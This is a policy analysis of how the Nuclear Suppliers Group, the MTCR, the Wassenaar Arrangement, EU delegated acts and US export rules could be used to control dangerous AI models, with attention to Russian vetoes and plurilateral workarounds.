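The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also shown little public interest in AI. South Africa, which chaired the group in 2024–25, wrote in the group's *Chair's Corner* that the 2025 plenary week would be an opportunity to consider "new and emerging technologies and their impact on transfer controls". The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation issued after the plenary, mentions neither AI nor emerging technology. Tropepi's May 2026 summary of three years' work and the long account of the group's rules published that month don't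 mention AI either. The meetings are confidential, so members may have discussed AI without announcing it. In 2025 they did finish revising their good-practice guidance on intangible transfers, where advice on model weights would naturally go.

The case of India shows how hard it is for the group's 48 governments to agree once a technical question becomes political. Since 1992, members had required safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities before supplying it with trigger-list items, unless the NPT recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, did not meet this condition. The United States wanted to trade with India and asked the group for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted, but in September 2008 the members agreed by consensus to allow supplies to India's safeguarded civilian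 facilities. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

India formally declared in May 2016 that it would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and Pakistan did the same nine days later. Both wanted to join the group, but China insisted that new members should belong to the NPT, and some other governments also wanted to settle how to treat countries outside the treaty before deciding on India. The group's rules don't settle the dispute, because they describe membership of the NPT or an equivalent agreement as a factor that members should consider. Ten years later, the IAEA document still lists both countries as adherents outside the group.

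The two decisions suggest that strong American pressure can win an exception for one country but may not overcome Chinese opposition to a lasting change in membership. Adding an AI entry to the control list might be easier than admitting India, since it would not change the balance between India and Pakistan, but it could still become part of the wider dispute over access to technology. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes how members say the group provides public goods, while developing states criticise its controls. China is a member of the group and also a leading critic of export-control regimes.

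The nuclear group is also used to judging countries. It reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Judging by country works well for reactor parts, which few private individuals try to buy, but it would not identify a dangerous customer in a country that every member trusts. The group would have no obvious reason to control a model that was dangerous only in biology or computer hacking.

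### The MTCR as a venue

The MTCR has a more relevant software entry than the nuclear regime, but it has fewer members, and China is not one of them. China's absence matters less for missile parts, which it has agreed to control, than it would for AI models, where Chinese companies are among the main suppliers. Russia has been an active member. Ryabkov's *Address by Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation* (2021) opened the regime's plenary in Sochi less than five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

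India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in June 2016, within days of a Nuclear Suppliers Group plenary in Seoul that had failed to admit it. China could object to India's admission in Seoul, but it was not a member of the MTCR. A smaller group without China may therefore agree more easily, but its agreements cover fewer of the countries that matter for AI.

At their 2022 plenary in Montreux, MTCR members adopted a message for the regime's 35th anniversary. In it, they pointed to "serious risks and challenges posed by intangible technology transfers" and said that they regularly update the annex to close gaps created by scientific and technological progress. Both statements could support work on AI, but neither commits members to it. SIPRI's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a crossroads* also counts technology among the regime's serious challenges, along with its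 structure and membership.

A new entry might not restrict much if members interpreted it freely, as the United States has done with drones. Category I has the same range and payload threshold for drones as for missiles, so it includes large military drones such as the Reaper. American manufacturers complained that the presumption of denial cost them sales while China, outside the regime, sold similar aircraft. The United States proposed looser rules for slower drones, but members did not reach a consensus. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. In September 2025 it announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft, instead of treating them like missiles.

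The MTCR's text did not change in either year, and the other members could not reverse the American decisions. The policy had some justification, because a remotely piloted aircraft that returns to base is very different from a ballistic missile. But the same freedom to interpret the text would let a government with a large AI industry decide that an agreed entry was not meant to restrict its companies' models.

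National discretion can also make controls stricter. A government that wanted to control missile surrogates could publish a broader reading of "specially designed" and apply it to its own exporters, without asking the other 34 members. If several governments did so, they would need the same definition, or a company could export from the country with the loosest one. Experts from the regimes already have a way to compare drafts. In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement reported informal technical contacts with the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group on their control lists.

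## How the regimes decide, and what Russia can block

A new entry on a Wassenaar control list begins as one government's proposal, and members take about a year to adopt it if nobody objects. Members have kept adopting changes since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but several of the most important proposals have failed. Western officials mostly blame Russia, which can block any change on its own.

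### A proposal's path through Wassenaar

Suppose Canada wanted to control AI models that can write exploits. It would submit a proposal in English at the start of the year, one of about 100 that members make annually, according to *Updating the control lists*, a training script from the French government agency Expertise France. The proposal would have to give the new wording and its background, explain how easily governments could apply the control, and identify any link with the other regimes. Canada could also consult other members informally at any time, for example by asking how they already classify such models.

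Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement take all decisions by consensus under its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996). Specialists from each country meet in the Experts Group in April, June and September, and take their binding vote in September. The changes they agree on go to the General Working Group, which deals with policy, and then to the plenary in December.

Russia could object at any of these stages. An objection in September would normally keep the Canadian entry out of the package that goes to the plenary, and one in December could undo months of technical agreement. Canada could then revise the text and try again the next year. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

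If the plenary approved the entry in December 2027, each government would still have to write it into national law. In the EU, this takes longest for military items. Member states first update a common list, then the Commission issues a directive in 24 languages, and France amends its own decree in the first quarter of the second year, which here would be early 2029. Dual-use items are quicker because a single EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

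A veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement also leaves gaps in the EU's dual-use list, a problem raised in the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). Some governments have since adopted blocked controls without waiting for the regime to agree.

### What Russia has blocked

Wassenaar members keep their discussions confidential. A government can also withdraw a proposal at any time, and may do so if it expects a veto. Outsiders usually learn of a veto only when an official talks about it, and most officials who do so represent governments that oppose Russia.

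The best-documented case concerns quantum technology. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook covering 2023, Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly" blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. Their source is a public talk by Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS. Estevez had direct knowledge of the American proposals, but he also had an interest in blaming Russia.

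There is less evidence about chipmaking equipment. In 2023 the Netherlands indicated that it would propose Wassenaar controls based on its own new rules. The Dutch trade minister thought consensus unlikely and said Russia might block the proposal. That was a prediction, so it does not show that Russia vetoed anything.

Other accounts describe Russian obstruction without identifying the items affected. The US official Thea Kendler said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023) that "Russia has hampered the updating of controls on emerging technologies." The Commission's white paper reports that Russia blocked important controls of this kind, but it relies on Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official. European ministers may well have had better evidence. The EU's trade commissioner spoke in Export Compliance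 Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) of controls that members had agreed on "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia".

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, says that several proposed additions to the Wassenaar control lists failed because of a Russian veto. In June 2026 SIPRI wrote that Russia had also been vetoing new control-list items in the nuclear and missile regimes, but it did not name the items. SIPRI's researchers have addressed meetings of the regimes, so they may know more than they can publish.

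The items the EU later controlled by itself are not all items that Russia vetoed. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes an EU update that added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings, 3D-printing machines and peptide synthesizers. Russia could not have blocked the peptide synthesizer entry, because it came from the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote.

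Russia has also blocked decisions unrelated to control lists. Brockmann and Héau report that it prevented agreement on future chairs and on public statements in the regimes it belongs to. Russia accepted so few countries as chairs that Brazil led the nuclear and missile regimes at the same time. Russia has also obstructed the admission of new members to Wassenaar, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. One member has blocked Albania's accession as well, but the European Commission has not said which.

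| Blocked or stalled decision | Evidence that Russia was responsible |
|---|---|
| Controls on certain quantum technologies | A senior US official named Russia, according to Brockmann and Héau |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | A Dutch minister predicted a possible veto; WorldECR later included the category among blocked technologies |
| Controls on 3D printing | WorldECR included the category, without details of a veto |
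| New items in the nuclear and missile regimes | SIPRI named Russia but not the items |
| Chairs and public statements | Brockmann and Héau named Russia |
| Montenegro's membership of Wassenaar | The Geopost named Russia |
| Albania's membership of Wassenaar | The Commission did not name the member responsible |

### What members still agreed on

Members submitted 105 proposals to Wassenaar in 2022 and adopted some of them in December, nine months after the invasion began. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's yearbook chapter on that year, lists new entries for supersonic flight technology and for certain electric motors that propel submarines. Members also updated controls on high-performance computers, lasers and equipment for jamming satellite navigation. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components, but could not agree on controls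 for the main emerging technologies.

Some failures had causes other than Russia. In 2022 members were discussing proposals on quantum technology, 3D printing, intercepting communications and jamming drones. Brockmann expected these to need more time regardless of politics, because it is hard to write controls on a fast-moving technology that do not soon become obsolete. Members had taken four years to correct their entries on intrusion software, well before the invasion.

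The December 2025 plenary again made modest changes. Members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, equipment for surveying the seabed, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They removed from the list certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair's statement, published by the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not mention AI.

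The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. There was no public sign of a chair's statement by 5 December, so it is too early to say whether members discussed AI there. In an August speech to a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, the head of the secretariat described the control lists as a "public good" for all countries but did not mention AI (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*).

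The nuclear suppliers have amended their lists since the invasion, for example by adding controls in 2023 on three processes connected with making or upgrading heavy water, which some reactors use. Missile regime members agreed on a few editorial changes and clarifications in 2022. Both groups needed Russia's consent, so Russia has clearly not tried to stop all work on the lists.

### What Russia wants from the regimes

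Most published explanations of Russia's vetoes come from Western analysts and officials. CSIS's analysts write that Russia sees the Wassenaar Arrangement (WA) as a way to maintain its international status and to veto proposals that might harm its economy or security. They add that Russia wants to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it".

Russia can cite the founding document to support that last aim and to accuse other members of ignoring the rules, since it promises that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". But the document also calls for cooperation to deny arms and sensitive dual-use items to military users when a state's behaviour causes serious concern. Most members regard the invasion of Ukraine as a breach of Wassenaar's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*.

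Western sanctions have given Russia a more practical reason to object. When the United States, the EU and others restricted trade with Russia in 2022, they based their restrictions partly on the regimes' control lists. Any new entry Russia agrees to may therefore be used in later sanctions against it. A Russian veto cannot stop Western governments from restricting the item anyway, but it denies them a text that all 42 members have endorsed.

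Still, Russia has shown that it values the regimes. It was chairing the missile regime when it invaded Ukraine, and most other members then stopped working with the Russian chair. The chair kept making official visits to countries outside the regime, first to Belarus, about a week after the invasion began, and later to the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan. Russia would probably not have continued these visits if it wanted the regime to collapse.

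### Would Russia veto a control on AI?

No government is publicly known to have proposed a Wassenaar entry for AI models that help people develop weapons, so Russia's past votes are the best guide to how it would respond. Its record on quantum technology suggests it would probably veto a broad entry. Like quantum computers, general AI models are an emerging technology with many civilian uses, and the United States and its allies already restrict related exports for strategic reasons. The entries Russia accepted in 2022 concerned more established military fields. Russia builds its own submarines and supersonic aircraft, so controls on foreign equipment may have seemed less threatening.

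There is also a precedent for a narrower control. Between 2016 and 2019, when Russia was already a member, Wassenaar added software "specially designed or modified" for offensive cyber operations to its munitions list, which covers military items. The entry might cover an AI model fine-tuned for a military hacking unit, though not a general model. Russia's consent to the entry is some evidence that it does not object to software controls on principle, though it might vote differently now.

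Russia could gain from keeping AI help away from terrorists, who might also attack Russians. In Wassenaar's founding document, members promise to prevent "individual terrorists", as well as groups, from acquiring dual-use technologies. The 2025 chair reported that members had reaffirmed the role of export controls in preventing this. But the chair doesn't need every member's approval to issue that statement, so it is weaker evidence of Russia's views than a text adopted by consensus.

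This shared interest is also weaker for hacking and drones than for chemical and biological weapons. Hacking and drones are the most likely subjects of a Wassenaar entry, where Russia's agreement would matter most, while the Australia Group handles chemical and biological weapons without Russia.

A new entry might do Russia little direct harm. The leading AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so few Russian exporters would need licences. An Indian company might need a licence to send a listed model to Russia, but India could approve it. Western sanctions could block many such transfers even without a Wassenaar entry. The main drawback for Russia would be political, because it would be supporting a new category of control that other members might later use against it.

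A proposal's wording could therefore affect whether Russia blocks it. Russia would have good reason to reject an entry for all models above a certain amount of training compute, because it would restrict useful civilian technology. It might accept an entry for specialized software that helps people make improvised weapons, especially if members presented it as a counter-terrorism measure. Even then it could demand a concession, perhaps on the choice of a chair or a new member. The evidence does not show that Russia would veto every AI control, but a government planning such a proposal should expect a veto unless Russian diplomats indicate otherwise.

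Russian consent would not be enough, because the other 41 members must also agree. If each had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.98⁴¹, or about 44%. Governments consult their allies, so their decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows why a large group can fail to agree even when almost everyone is in favour.

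The United States might be one of the less willing members. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant" and wanted to devote fewer resources to groups like Wassenaar. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings that month. An AI proposal would need American specialists to explain what the leading models can do, and it would have little effect if the United States did not apply the resulting controls.

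### What members would have to tell Russia

Russia's membership would cause trouble even if it never voted against an AI control. Wassenaar members share information with all other members about suspicious purchases, weapons projects and refused licences. For items on the sensitive part of the dual-use list, they are supposed to report each relevant refusal within 60 days. If Japan refused a company a licence to export listed model weights to a buyer in a country outside the arrangement, Russia would learn that the transaction had worried Japan and roughly what the buyer had wanted.

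These notices are less help to other members when the suspicious buyer is Russian, because Russia is a member and the founding document requires notices only for exports to countries outside the arrangement. If Japan refused to send the same weights to Moscow, these rules would not require it to report the refusal. Members can still warn one another privately, but not every member is included in those exchanges, and a company in a country that missed the warning might make the sale.

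Even proposing a control could give Russia useful information. If Canada proposed listing models that write exploits, it would have to explain why, and other members' experts would reasonably ask which models had passed which tests. Detailed answers could show Russian intelligence which weights were worth stealing, or which tasks current models could already do. Canada could share the most sensitive results only with its allies, but then it would be asking the remaining members to accept the entry on trust.

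This matters more for AI than for most hardware. A country that learns the threshold for a controlled laser still has to build or buy the laser, but someone who learns how testers got a model to produce dangerous instructions may be able to repeat the method the same day. Members could try to agree on general wording in the full group and share test methods only within a smaller one, although this would make it harder to define models by measured capability.

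### Removing or suspending Russia

Wassenaar's founding document has rules for admitting members but none for expelling or suspending them. A US Commerce Department official acknowledged this gap in Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes*. Other members could propose to remove Russia, but the decision would need consensus, so Russia would have to agree. They could also propose a rule denying a state a vote on its own membership, but adopting it would require consensus too.

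CSIS notes that countries have rarely expelled others from international bodies. The closest example it gives is Venezuela, which the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended indefinitely in 2016. CSIS also warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other countries, and Wassenaar could lose several members instead of one. It names India and Türkiye among the participants that make the arrangement broad. Losing India would especially weaken AI controls because of the size of its software industry.

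A milder option is for members to stop cooperating with Russia on everything that does not require its vote. Most of the missile regime's members did this during Russia's chairmanship, while their technical experts kept meeting. A boycott lets governments show disapproval and protect some information, but adding an AI model to a control list would still require Russia's vote.

Western governments could also leave the Wassenaar Arrangement and keep using its existing lists. In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which would either exclude Russia or carry on without its involvement, but they reached no conclusion. CSIS warns that dissolving the arrangement could undermine the laws of the many countries that rely on its lists. Russia, a major arms supplier, would no longer have even a political commitment to control the listed items.

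## Controls adopted by some members without consensus

Wassenaar's control lists are a minimum, and any member may require licences for other items under its own law. Since 2023 several Western members and Japan have done so for much the same technologies, often in similar wording. These plurilateral controls do not require a decision by the regime, so Russia cannot veto them.

### Matching national lists

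In May and June 2023, Japan and the Netherlands each adopted controls on chipmaking equipment, and Spain published a list that included quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The European Commission noted that some of these national lists built on discussions inside the regimes. CSIS records that in 2024 France (February), the United Kingdom (March), Canada (June) and Italy (July) introduced new controls on quantum computers, advanced semiconductors or both.

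A control by one country achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine from another. Norway, which introduced its own controls that October, said their effect was "dependent on as many countries as possible" adopting the same ones. But countries did not have to coordinate, and some national lists had different aims. Lithuania's list of June 2023 banned exports of broad customs categories, including aircraft engines and measuring devices, to limit foreign states' ability to wage war in Ukraine.

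### The American waiver

The United States joined other members in adopting such controls on 6 September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The rule added 18 entries to the American control list and revised nine others. It took effect the same day, and BIS invited comments afterwards.

The new entries require a licence for every destination, but BIS waives the requirement for countries that have put equivalent controls on the same item. In December 2024, for example, an American company could export an advanced metal 3D printer covered by the rule to Finland without a licence, because Finland had a matching control. It needed a licence for Germany, but officials would presume approval because Germany was a close partner. They would presume denial for China and consider a sale to Brazil on its merits.

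The waiver rewards governments for copying the American text, since their companies can then buy from American suppliers with less paperwork. It also allows exports among the qualifying countries. Governments took up the offer unevenly, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows. These were the countries that qualified for four of the items on 2 December 2024:

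| Country | Metal 3D printers | Cooling systems for quantum computers | Quantum computers | Software for quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Japan, New Zealand, Slovenia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | No | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | No | No |

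Spain had controlled additive manufacturing since May 2023, more than a year before the United States, but still did not qualify for 3D printers. Presumably its wording did not match the American parameters closely enough. If two friendly governments can write mismatched controls for printers, they could easily do the same for AI models, for which nobody has agreed parameters.

The rule also shows that export controls can be precise when a physical threshold separates sensitive products from ordinary ones. Many quantum processors work at about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero, but ordinary chips generally work only down to about −40 °C. Engineers therefore keep the control electronics outside the refrigerator and run cables in, and the mass of cables makes it hard to build larger machines. Chips that work in the cold would remove that obstacle, so BIS controls those designed to operate at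 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or below. Phones and cars rarely need such chips. There is no comparable threshold for distinguishing AI models that can help a weapon-maker from those that can help a chemistry student.

BIS was less strict about foreign staff. More than half of American degrees in quantum science go to temporary residents, and BIS thought requiring deemed-export licences for staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress in the field. It gave employers a general licence instead. They must report each year on the foreign staff who receive the technology, and tell BIS within 30 days when one leaves. American AI companies also depend on foreign researchers, so a control on model weights would probably need a similar licence.

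### How the EU listed items that Wassenaar had not adopted

National lists work badly inside the EU because goods move freely between its members. In its 2024 White Paper, the Commission gave the example of a Spanish company that is not allowed to export a product to a country outside the EU. The company can sell the product to a customer in another member state that has no such control, and the customer can then export it legally.

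The EU's Dual-Use Regulation offers a partial remedy. When a member state notifies the Commission of its national list, the Commission publishes it, and other member states may then require licences for the same items. The Commission found several faults in this system. Governments did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, and they could not tell which others had followed it. Some countries' laws did not let them adopt another state's list openly. Most governments that used the published lists applied them, or planned to, as catch-all controls, informing exporters one at a time, so any exporter that had not been informed could continue exporting the items as before.

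The Commission saw two ways to put the blocked items on the common EU list. It could propose a law, which the European Parliament and the Council would both have to pass. Or it could amend the list itself by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation allowed it to do this only to reflect commitments that member states had "accepted as members" of the regimes, or treaties they had ratified.

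The European Commission chose to add the new controls by delegated act. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) states that the power to update the control list this way covers commitments not yet on Wassenaar's own list. The Commission adopted the act on 8 September, and Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The new list took effect on 15 November as Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, just under six months after the member states' notice.

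The EU numbers its additions separately, as the "500 series", according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The EU's entry for quantum computers is 4A506, and the American one is 4A906. The United Kingdom planned to adopt similar controls, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

The Commission used the same power again in 2026, announcing the next update on 14 September. Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 appeared in the EU's official journal on 19 November and took effect the following day. The Brussels Times reported that the update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with more commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar.

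Neither update is known to have added an AI model. Hogan Lovells' summary of the 2025 additions mentions none, and neither does *Check your material master*, a guide to the 2026 additions from AEB, which sells export-compliance software. Neither summary is exhaustive, but both would very likely have mentioned the EU's first control on AI models. The 2026 additions include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on chips, equipment for producing silicon carbide fibres, more types of integrated circuit, and compressor technology for gas turbines. Several of these items help companies build the hardware that AI runs on. The guide also mentions some "libraries" under information security, but that category covers encryption and related products.

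### Is the legal basis sound?

The Commission's use of Article 17 is open to challenge. It wrote in the White Paper that, except in very limited areas, the EU "does not have the necessary legal provisions" to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes. But 20 months later it did something close to that without changing the law. It argues that the law refers to what member states have accepted, and that a state can accept a commitment as a Wassenaar member even if the arrangement has not adopted it. The Commission had already described this option in the White Paper.

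The wording is harder to apply to Cyprus, which does not belong to Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member. The Commission could answer that the word "also" in the member states' notice allows for this, and that 26 of the 27 member states belong to Wassenaar.

The Commission received its delegated power for five years from 9 September 2021 and had to report on its use at least nine months before that period ended, so by early December 2025, but its report is dated 24 July 2026. The Commission asked for a tacit extension of another five years. The 2026 update presumably relies on one, since the Commission announced the update just after the first period ended.

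These doubts may never matter in practice, because all the governments wanted the controls, and Parliament and the Council let the 2025 act take effect. But a company that loses a large sale could ask a court to decide what "accepted as members" means. A control on AI models would be tempting to challenge, because the sums could be large and the link to Wassenaar could be weak.

The Commission may yet get a clearer power. In June 2026 it launched an evaluation of the whole regulation (European Commission, *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026). It had hoped to do this in early 2025. The evaluation will not necessarily lead to a common export-control policy, because larger member states have resisted one (Bora and Rueda, 2025).

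### "Wassenaar minus one" and proposals for a new regime

Some officials and analysts have considered more radical changes. CSIS describes three versions of a "Wassenaar minus one": expelling Russia (which would need Russia's own vote), founding a new regime, or keeping Wassenaar and expanding licence waivers among countries with similar controls.

A new regime could write its own rules on voting and membership, but its founders would first have to agree on its purpose. CSIS's analysts report that European governments worry about controls that explicitly target China, which could retaliate against their trade. The analysts also write that the experts they follow consider a new institution impractical for most governments. Those experts see waivers as the future of export controls and the current matching rules as, in effect, a multilateral regime.

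Companies have mixed views. VDMA, an association of engineering firms, wanted Wassenaar members to apply the controls they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry groups called for the EU to set up its own export-control regime. Exporters have a reason to ask for shared controls, since a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than several conflicting ones.

For the longer term, CSIS describes proposals for small regimes modelled on the G7 that would include technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Small groups can share intelligence and decide quickly. CSIS considers existing groups such as AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, too narrow for this purpose. It also mentions an effort to bring "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications" into the Wassenaar framework, but gives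 no details. None of the new regimes it discusses is specifically for AI models or advanced computing.

The United States has at least drawn up a list of possible members. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on AI chips and some closed model weights, with an exception for a group of allies, as Export Compliance Daily reported. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) reproduces the list of 18 partners, which includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It includes only ten EU members and leaves out the other 17, including Poland and Austria, although all 27 share a single market. An American government could hardly ask the EU to adopt a common control on AI models while excluding most of its members from the exception.

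### What the method gains and loses

Plurilateral controls are faster than consensus, though by less than the American rule suggests. BIS needed no transition period for most items, whereas a new technology can take up to three years to get through Wassenaar. But the EU listed quantum computers and 3D printers about two and a half years after Spain did. Even the changes that Wassenaar agreed in December 2025, which Russia had accepted, took almost a year to reach the EU list. Avoiding the veto removes one cause of delay, but governments still need time to agree among themselves and change their laws.

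Control lists still differ even after a common text exists. The Netherlands changed its national measures within days of the 2025 EU update to fit it, but other national controls remain. The Commission published another compilation of them in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Exporters still have to check the EU list and any national list that applies to them.

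Controls adopted this way also lose some standing outside the group. Wassenaar's list is agreed by 42 states, including Russia, India and Türkiye, while a list by a dozen American allies looks more like alliance policy. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply controls similar to Wassenaar's without being members, and they would have to decide separately whether to follow a smaller group. The EU's action may help, because many countries copy its combined list and could adopt the 500 series along with everything else. But the separate numbering makes those entries easy to leave out.

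China has particular reason to doubt the group's motives. *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* (National Law Review, 2024) describes the September rule as largely aimed at stopping China and other adversaries from advancing in AI. BIS also referred repeatedly to supporting "U.S. technology leadership", mostly to explain why American firms should be allowed to keep their foreign staff and partners. The phrase does not prove that the controls were protectionist, but a Chinese diplomat would still quote it to argue that they were.

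European companies also have reason to suspect the motives behind export controls. China received 25% by value of the EU dual-use exports made under individual and general authorisations in 2024, more than any other destination. Under American pressure, the Dutch government restricted sales by ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. When a control costs a Dutch company more than its American competitors, it is hard to tell whether the purpose is security or industrial policy. Acting through the EU gives a small country some protection, because other governments cannot as easily single it out for pressure or punishment.

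Controls on dangerous AI help would arouse less suspicion if they were narrow. For example, a rule for models that have failed a test on nerve agents would be difficult to describe as a way to hurt trade rivals. Outsiders would probably treat a rule for all models above a certain amount of training compute as an extension of the existing restrictions on chips.

### The route for an AI model

If Canada's proposal to control models that can write exploits reached Wassenaar in 2027 and Russia vetoed it, Canada could put the entry on its own list the next year. The United States could add matching text, require a licence to export the weights of such models to any country, and waive it for Canada and other countries with equivalent controls. American law would still oblige the government to seek a Wassenaar entry, so the allies could present their rule as a temporary measure.

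The EU would come next. If all its member states accepted the same commitment as Canada, the Commission could list the models by a delegated act, perhaps six months later. A government that expects a veto in Wassenaar may still want to submit its proposal there, because even a failed proposal might help the EU justify the control. The commitments that the EU used in 2025 largely concerned technologies that members had already discussed in Wassenaar, and it would be harder to argue that states had accepted a control "as members" if nobody had ever proposed it there.

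Each EU government would have strong bargaining power in these negotiations, since the 2025 update relied on a commitment they had all accepted. A country with an ambitious AI company could refuse, and the others would then have to use national lists or a new law. National lists would be even easier to evade for model weights than for machines. The Spanish company in the Commission's example has to ship its product to another member state before exporting it from there, while a company with model weights could copy them to a server in that state in an afternoon.

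The entry would be just as hard to write without a vote. Without a shared capability test, the American waiver might apply to a model in one country and not in another. If the drafters kept the usual exemption for published software, the control would cover only closed weights.

Which countries' participation matters depends on the kind of model. For closed general models, the United States could do a great deal alone, because American companies own most of the leading ones. Its partners would matter because those companies store weights or serve customers there. If a country qualified for the waiver but enforced its own control poorly, it would be easy to send the weights on from there. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU would be obvious first members, and any other country with large data centres that hold such weights would be worth adding.

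A larger group of governments can adopt controls together when they feel strongly enough. The European Commission counts 39 members, including Switzerland and Taiwan, in the coalition that adopted substantially similar export controls against Russia after it invaded Ukraine. These members had a common enemy and saw the war in the news every day. An AI-assisted attack might produce the same unity, but a licensing proposal based on what a model could do probably would not.

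The allies have less need of this route for specialised biological tools, because the Australia Group can still agree on changes without Russia. The developers of these tools are also spread across far more countries than a small coalition could include.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If the members stopped their own companies from releasing a dangerous model, a Chinese developer could publish one nearly as good, and people inside the coalition could download it too. The control would work only if China accepted a similar limit. The American waiver gives China little reason to do so, since the 2024 rule eases trade with America's partners but applies a presumption of denial to China.

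## The United States' controls on AI models

The United States has twice used its own export law to control AI models without waiting for a regime to agree. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced models on its control list, but never enforced the entry. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of the company's newest models, then withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

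### The 2025 entry for model weights

Entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of AI models, was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule was mainly about AI chips and came out a week before President Biden left office. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mince's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that it covered only closed models, so developers who published their weights needed no licence. The number 4E091 belongs to the technology entries for computers, so BIS treated weights as technology rather than software.

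BIS gave weapons uplift as one of its reasons for the control, citing an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting. But a specialised model of that kind would probably have fallen below the threshold, since even Evo 2 is far below it. The entry would mostly have covered the largest general chatbots.

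The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed firms headquartered in 18 partner countries to receive controlled weights without a licence if they kept them in a secure data centre outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A Japanese firm could therefore have stored them in Brazil. The data centre had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, limit how fast data could leave through each interface, and vet staff who had unescorted access.

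BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to American export controls. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian company, even if it had fine-tuned the model first.

Foreigners could still have used the models online. BIS told approved data centres abroad that it did not prohibit such access, and would do so only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The entry would therefore have made no difference to a novice looking for weapons advice. It would have mattered more to a foreign government that wanted its own copy of the weights, which it could run without the developer's safeguards.

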